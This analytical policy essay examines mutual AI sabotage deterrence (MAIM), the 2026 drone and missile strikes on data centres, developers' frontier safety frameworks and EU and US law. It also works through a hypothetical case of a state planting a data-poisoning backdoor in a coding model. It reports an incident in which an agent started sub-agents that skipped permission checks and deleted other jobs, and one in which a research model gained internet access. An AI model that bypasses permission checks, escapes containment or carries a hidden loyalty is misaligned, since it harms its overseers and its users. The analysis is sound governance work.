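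To make this stand-off less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also advise states to build data centres far from cities, allow inspections, and develop better cyberattacks so that they have less need for missiles. They hope that countries could eventually carry out a slow recursion together under international supervision.

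Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to leave their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage by rival states. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack. The recommended security for AI projects would stop well-financed terrorists but not the top operations of the most capable states, which is closer to RAND's SL3 than to SL5.

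Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation, as analysts of nuclear deterrence did, and not calling for attacks on other countries' AI facilities. This is a fair defence of their prediction, but it does not cover their advice to prepare more cyberattacks against AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the prediction and the advice are hard to separate, and they examine only the prediction. The advice could still be useful if the prediction is wrong. For example, clearer communication would help even if sabotage turned out to be a poor deterrent.

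### Can states see what their rivals are building?

A state has to know when a rival is close to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest article in the magazine AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, warns that a state might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. For instance, if China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, American spies could wrongly conclude that it was close to superintelligence.

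The article gives four reasons to expect such mistakes:

- Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms are not. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers had relied on more efficient methods.
- A breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to respond.
- At least a dozen American companies are developing advanced models, many of them at several sites, which gives spies a lot to watch.
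- Spying can itself raise tensions, because an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it too.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely. However, they argue that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, and that MAIM at least encourages inspections that would reduce it.

### How often would an alarm be right?

An invented example shows how much false alarms matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has a dangerous project in any given year. Monitoring catches 80% of dangerous projects but also raises an alarm in 10% of harmless years. Over 1,000 such years, the results would on average be:

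| | Dangerous project | No dangerous project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are correct, so a state that attacked after every alarm would attack a harmless project about 70% of the time.

The state might attack anyway. If sabotage always worked and the attacker's losses were the same whether or not the alarm was right, attacking would be worthwhile whenever the harm from a dangerous project was more than 135 ÷ 40, or about 3.4, times those losses. A government that feared foreign domination could easily think the harm was that great. Covert sabotage would pass this test more easily than a missile strike, because it would cost less and carry less risk of war.

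The threat could also deter the rival despite the false alarms. A dangerous project would have an 80% chance of provoking an attack, compared with 10% in a harmless year, so the rival would have good reason to avoid dangerous projects. But over ten harmless years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A state that expected to eventually be attacked without cause would have reason to hide its data centres or threaten to retaliate.

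Successful deterrence would make the alarms even less reliable. If it cut the yearly chance of a dangerous project from 5% to 1%, only about 7% of alarms would be correct. Analysts would need to remember that most alarms were false, even if they had just seen several convincing reports.

Reducing false alarms would improve the system most. At the original 5% risk, catching every dangerous project would raise the share of correct alarms only from 30% to 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 81%. Inspectors might do this by confirming that a suspicious data centre was running ordinary services. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect a site's code and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing company secrets.

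### Red lines and retaliation

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China would attack an American project. The United States could make a series of small advances, none of which seemed worth a war, until it was too late for China to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the start of an intelligence recursion would be a clear enough line. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to shut down the US power grid.

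A recursion is a clearer limit than a vague term such as human-level AI, but companies can automate their research one task at a time, so there may be no obvious day on which it becomes fully autonomous. The power grid is also an imperfect comparison, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a recursion would take place inside a company's data centres.

The time available to respond is also disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja write that another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks. They say that in most forecasts it would take months or years. If Abecassis is right, a state would have to act before the recursion began, when it would have much weaker evidence of danger.

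Even a state that spotted a dangerous project in time might be afraid to attack it. Wildeford and Delaney point to a 2018 US policy document that allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might expect them to. In that case, China's threat of sabotage would not be credible.

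Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics compare MAIM too closely with nuclear deterrence. MAD relies on retaliation, so a state must know who attacked it and still be able to strike back. Under MAIM, a state attacks first to disable a project, so neither condition is necessary. This answers some of Wildeford and Delaney's objections, but not their worry about what the victim would do next. A victim that did not know who was responsible might retaliate against the wrong state.

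Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI project if it gives in to the threat, but also if it ignores the threat and is attacked, so it may have little reason to give in, especially if the attack might fail. To change the state's decision, the threat would have to include further harm, such as the loss of expensive data centres or a wider war. Quiet sabotage is the safest option for the attacker, but it adds the least to the victim's losses.

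Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Both effects are plausible, but they are much more modest benefits than preventing the race.

### When only missiles are left

Better security could make MAIM more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles. A government that suspected a dangerous project would then have to choose between doing nothing and risking a war.

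This puts MAIM in conflict with the case for protecting models from theft. A developer that reached SL5 would be much safer from foreign spies, but rival states would lose most of their options between spying and bombing. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore leave some projects vulnerable on purpose. That would be hard to justify to a developer, because a spy who could sabotage a dangerous training run could also steal or tamper with a harmless model.

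International inspections could reduce this conflict, since rivals would fear a well-protected project less if they could check what it was doing. But they would have to agree on the inspections before the protection was complete. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States protects and hides its projects and threatens massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong agreements.

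### Attacks on data centres in 2026

States attacked data centres in two wars in 2026, though none of the attacks appears to have been aimed at stopping the development of superintelligence. On 1 March, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, drones hit and damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attack disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which called the attack the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider.

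Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain data centre because such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the US military used AWS to run Claude for some intelligence tasks. It was unclear whether the attack affected any military work, and AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim.

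In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). Satellite images supported the claim of a strike, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted*. In September, AWS announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, or recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026).

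The following month, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex. This was retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

These cases support the claim that data centres are easy to damage. Iran did not need hypersonic missiles in March, and Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that an attacker could take a site offline by knocking out some of its cooling equipment. The attacks also weaken Wildeford and Delaney's point that governments regard missile strikes on data centres as unthinkable. But in both wars the countries were already fighting, and a strike on an American or Chinese training centre in peacetime would be a far more serious decision.

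After the attacks, most AWS customers in the UAE resumed work elsewhere by using backups or copying data that was still accessible. An AI developer with copies of its weights in several places could similarly keep its model after losing a data centre. The chips would be harder to replace, so a strike would probably do more to delay the next model than to damage the existing one.

Governments and companies may respond by protecting their sites better. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But a rival that followed Hendrycks and colleagues' reasoning might see an underground AI data centre as a sign of dangerous ambitions.

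### What sabotage would do to alignment

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes mutual sabotage as one of several possible futures, in which countries keep one another's AI systems too weak to be dangerous. They might do so through repeated attacks, or each might hold back to avoid provoking one. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, MIRI considers this a possible default, but says it would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well and sabotage them.

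Sabotage could help alignment by delaying a reckless project. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a recursion at full speed would probably end in loss of control, because current safeguards are unreliable and nobody could safely rehearse the later stages. If they are right, even a crude attack might prevent a catastrophe. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest threatening projects that use the riskiest methods. If a developer expected an attack only when it removed people from its research, it would have a reason to keep them involved.

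However, sabotage could also damage safety work. Researchers who test and align a model often need the same data centres as those who make it more capable, so an attacker could not easily disrupt only one group. Covertly corrupting training data to make a model less capable might also change its behaviour in other ways. A developer who did not know about the tampering might blame those changes on a good alignment method and stop using it. A missile strike would destroy chips without changing surviving copies of the weights, so although covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, it is more likely to leave a developer with a model it misunderstands.

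The threat of sabotage could also push a developer to rush to finish before a rival noticed, spread training across secret sites, or keep outside safety testers away. An attack that slowed only the leading project would also shrink its lead, which in the model of racing teams makes the leader take more risks.

Whether developers hurry depends on how likely they think they are to escape sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that deterrence could slow both sides. A developer certain to be stopped would gain nothing by rushing, but the monitoring in the invented example misses one dangerous project in five. A government that badly wanted superintelligence might accept those odds and cut its safety testing to finish sooner. Inspections would reduce that temptation more safely than extra attacks, but they would require AI companies to give foreign inspectors some access to the systems they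 are trying to protect from foreign spies.

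## What developers' safety frameworks and the law require

The leading American developers say they want to protect their AI projects from foreign sabotage, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want some projects to stay vulnerable to it. The developers' firmest commitments, however, do not cover attacks by the most capable states. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which protections each ability requires. The European Union, California and New York have since added legal duties.

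The frameworks require stronger security once a model's capabilities cross certain thresholds. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company has to guard its weights more closely, because a thief could remove its safeguards. Capability thresholds make sense for theft, where the danger depends on what the model can do. They suit tampering less well, because a hidden flaw in a fairly ordinary coding model could do great damage if enough companies used it.

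### Anthropic's promises and its recommendations

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- being trusted with so much sensitive work that the AI could carry out serious sabotage itself
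- replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. For both weapons thresholds, Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it introduced in May 2025. It designed the security part of ASL-3 to protect model weights against non-state attackers.

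Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter. At the thresholds for new weapons and automated research, it recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop standard operations by leading state-backed groups. At the automated research threshold, it also wants companies to guard against unauthorised changes to a model and against their own staff, including the chief executive. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

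Anthropic's plan for automated research includes ambitious security projects, which the company said in April it had launched (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by insiders, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. This would be one of the few measures in the three frameworks aimed directly at secret tampering. However, Anthropic describes the detailed goals behind such plans as public targets rather than hard commitments.

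### What Anthropic has loosened and tightened

Anthropic has narrowed its security promises several times. In October 2024 it dropped a commitment to protect models at the level below ASL-3 against distillation, saying those models were not yet dangerous enough. In May 2025, eight days before it put ASL-3 into effect, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that the standard must protect against. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

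The company argued that large numbers of people would get help with weapons more easily through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model. This argument is reasonable if the main danger is many amateurs using an unguarded model. It doesn't address a state that wants a single copy, or one that wants an employee to alter the model without stealing it.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. The revision also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months.

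Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the protections are good enough. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must also approve. Outside experts have to review a risk report only if it covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual check of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether they worked.

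### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company says its protections do not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by states with new zero-days. It also redacted its caveats about six of the ten security controls it lists, without identifying which six.

The report also claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), this term covers misalignment that someone causes on purpose, including by poisoning data. Anthropic's security is not designed to stop the attackers best able to do this, so the claim has to rest partly on other grounds, such as how hard it is to plant a dangerous goal or how likely testing is to find it.

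One incident in the report suggests where tampering might go unnoticed. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned about the agents only because of the deletion. It believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would probably have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but the monitoring still does not cover every employee. An engineer recruited by an outside actor could look for the same gap and avoid deletions that would reveal the tampering.

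Suppliers were another weak point. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. They did not get access to any model weights. The key worked for about two weeks, and Anthropic blocked it within 90 minutes of finding out. Anthropic's account probably describes the same unauthorised use of Mythos that was reported that month.

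For 11 months, Anthropic had also let its suppliers' contractors use models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the report. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. But the episode shows that a company can believe for almost a year that a missing safeguard is working, even when no attacker is hiding the problem.

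The Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but did not. Mowshowitz thinks it should do so next time.

### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a level of security for each dangerous ability. Version 3.1, published on 17 April, uses RAND's scale and adds "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

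| Ability | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| Serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ |
| Serious help with cyberattacks | 2+ |
| Large-scale harmful manipulation of people | 2+ |
| Substantially accelerating AI development | 3 |
| Fully automating the work of any team improving AI at Google | 4 |

The April revision raised the first three to Level 2+. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but argues that defenders could adapt and that stronger security would slow innovation too much. For weapons, it argues that the groups a model would help most probably couldn't steal it. It overlooks the possibility that a more capable thief could steal the model and publish it, although it acknowledges in the framework that a leak could be very damaging.

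Google DeepMind covers tampering more explicitly than Anthropic's plan does. It defines security as preventing the "exfiltration or unauthorized modification" of weights, where exfiltration means getting them out of the company. It lists measures that Level 2+ "may include", such as reviewing training data for signs of tampering, background checks and a dedicated team for insider threats. The company says it follows RAND's goals for each level but not RAND's specific lists of controls, so an outsider could not use those lists to check whether Google DeepMind had reached a level.

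An internal "governance function" at Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company can continue with a model whose security falls short of the recommended level if it judges the security adequate for other reasons. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the higher security level but calls the governance section thin and notes the lack of accountability to outsiders.

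### OpenAI's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A High rating in any of these areas requires stronger security, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. For self-improvement, High means the model helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as a capable research-engineer assistant for each of them would. That threshold is much lower than the full automation for which Google DeepMind recommends Level 4.

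OpenAI's framework lists security practices but doesn't name the strongest attacker they should stop, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI would have broken its own rules if a state's attack succeeded. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

If a model reaches the Critical risk level, OpenAI has to control the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The 2025 text did not specify which safeguards would achieve this, and required OpenAI to stop further development until it had specified them. In August 2026, OpenAI said its upcoming Astra model might have reached Critical for cyberattacks and announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).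 OpenAI had to write the missing rules at some point, but it was doing so when it already had a model they would apply to and a commercial interest in the outcome.

### Conditions that depend on competitors

All three companies let their rivals' behaviour affect their own standards. Anthropic says that if it has a model that can automate AI research and no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If every close competitor has strong protections, it will delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better protection, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it if the cost is similar, but will not necessarily delay.

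These conditions do not cover a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases it has not listed, but it has not promised to. In the model of racing teams, the leader cuts safety most when it has a narrow lead over a hostile rival.

Google DeepMind can judge its security adequate if its security measures match those other developers apply to similar models. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and conclude that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

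There is a sensible argument for applying such exceptions to theft. If criminals can already download an equally dangerous model, guarding another one closely prevents little harm. The argument does not work for tampering, because a backdoor in Gemini would harm the people who use Gemini, however badly another company protects its own model. The frameworks would be more consistent if they applied these exceptions only to theft and kept a fixed standard for preventing unauthorised changes to models.

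### The pauses of autumn 2026

Developers can also take precautions that their written rules don't require. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue, and Anthropic would not release new frontier models to the general public until its misuse filters improved.

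Six weeks is enough to fix known weaknesses, such as gaps in monitoring, but far too short to build the isolated facilities and new hardware that SL5 requires. The delay may also do little to slow AI overall. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Its value for security depends instead on what Anthropic fixes before training begins.

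OpenAI described its own changes that month in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

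OpenAI designed these measures mainly to contain a model, but some also protect against outsiders. Without a live connection, an attacker has one fewer route for sending commands to a training run or stealing its weights. The measures would protect much less against poisoned documents collected before training or an employee who is allowed to change the data. Someone would also have to notice a problem before ordering a halt.

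### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models and the computers they run on with adequate cybersecurity. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

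The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the act. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must comply in another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

Each signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders, outsiders other than states, and any other attackers the signatory should expect. A signatory can still argue about how sophisticated an insider it needs to stop. It can also argue that it shouldn't expect attacks by states, but that would be hard to defend if it warns investors about foreign spies.

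The code's required measures include encrypting weights, recording everywhere the company stores them, running background checks on people with access, and checking training data for signs of tampering. On training data, the code is stronger than Google DeepMind's framework, which gives that check only as an example.

A signatory has to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, such as the theft of its weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it. The limit is two days if the model was involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure, and ten if it was involved in a death.

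A model is exempt from the code's security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Downloadable models are at most about a year behind the best closed ones, so many models could lose this protection while businesses are still using them. Like the frameworks' exceptions for weak competitors, the exemption is reasonable if the concern is theft, but it leaves users exposed to tampering.

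### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

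This wording covers tampering and theft by insiders and outsiders, but SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. A developer can therefore comply by openly promising weak security and delivering it. Promising more than it delivers is risky, because California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion.

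Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or modification, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign government stole a model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it under this part of the law.

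New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As the legislature first passed it in June 2025, it would have required developers to report the theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, if the incident clearly increased the risk of a disaster. The governor signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, and the act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

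The companies have begun to write separate documents for these laws. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. The framework includes sections on security and on reporting incidents to authorities.

### If a state secretly altered a model before release

An invented case shows how the rules would work together. A foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer at a leading American developer. The engineer adds examples to the post-training data that teach a coding model to leave security flaws in software for one country's government. The developer doesn't notice and releases the model in March 2027. The developer discovers the change on 1 June, and nobody has been hurt.

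| Rule | Prevention | Detection | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Present protections exclude sophisticated insiders | Planned searches of development logs; tests of the model's behaviour | Probably in the next risk report, possibly redacted |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Covers insiders and modification, but Level 2+ is not designed to stop states | Review of training data, as an example | Aims to inform governments of a serious risk to public safety |
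| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Security practices, with no strongest attacker named | No specific check for tampering by a state | Left mainly to legal reporting |
| EU code | Must address insiders, and states if the developer should expect them | Must check training data for tampering | By 6 June, if this is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| SB 53 | Must describe its protections and follow them | No specific test | By 16 June, but only in certain cases |
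| RAISE Act | Similar to California | No specific test | By 4 June, in broadly similar cases |

The EU code would do the most to prevent the attack, because it requires some defence against insiders and allows large fines. But the developer could have checked the data as required and still missed the examples. The Commission would then have to show that the developer's security was inadequate, which a successful attack by a state would not prove on its own.

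The developer's duty to disclose would depend on how the service interfered, which matters little to the victims. If the service had broken in and altered the weights itself, the EU's five-day reporting limit would almost certainly apply. It is less clear that an engineer misusing legitimate access counts as a cybersecurity breach. If the service had instead planted the examples on public websites, the developer would have a stronger argument that there was no breach to report, because nobody would have gained access to its systems.

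In California, the developer would probably not have to report the flaws if nobody had been hurt. That could change if the engineer had given the model a secret loyalty, because SB 53 also treats a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident if the model does it to get around controls or monitoring, it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A secretly loyal model that hid its aims could meet that definition without injuring anyone. A simple backdoor probably would not, because the model would not be deceiving anyone on purpose.

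Even a prompt report would go to a government office, not to the customers who had used the model to write software. Those customers would need to know quickly, because the flaws would remain in their programs after the developer withdrew the model. Contracts or other cybersecurity laws might require a warning, but the incident rules in the EU code and the two state laws do not guarantee one.

The rules would be harder to apply if the developer's own government had lawfully ordered the change in secret. The developer would have approved the modification, so it would not be "unauthorized" under California's law. The EU code might still apply, because a developer has to assess the risks of the model it sells in Europe regardless of who asked for the change. The developer could then have to either conceal a risk from the AI Office or disobey its own government's order.
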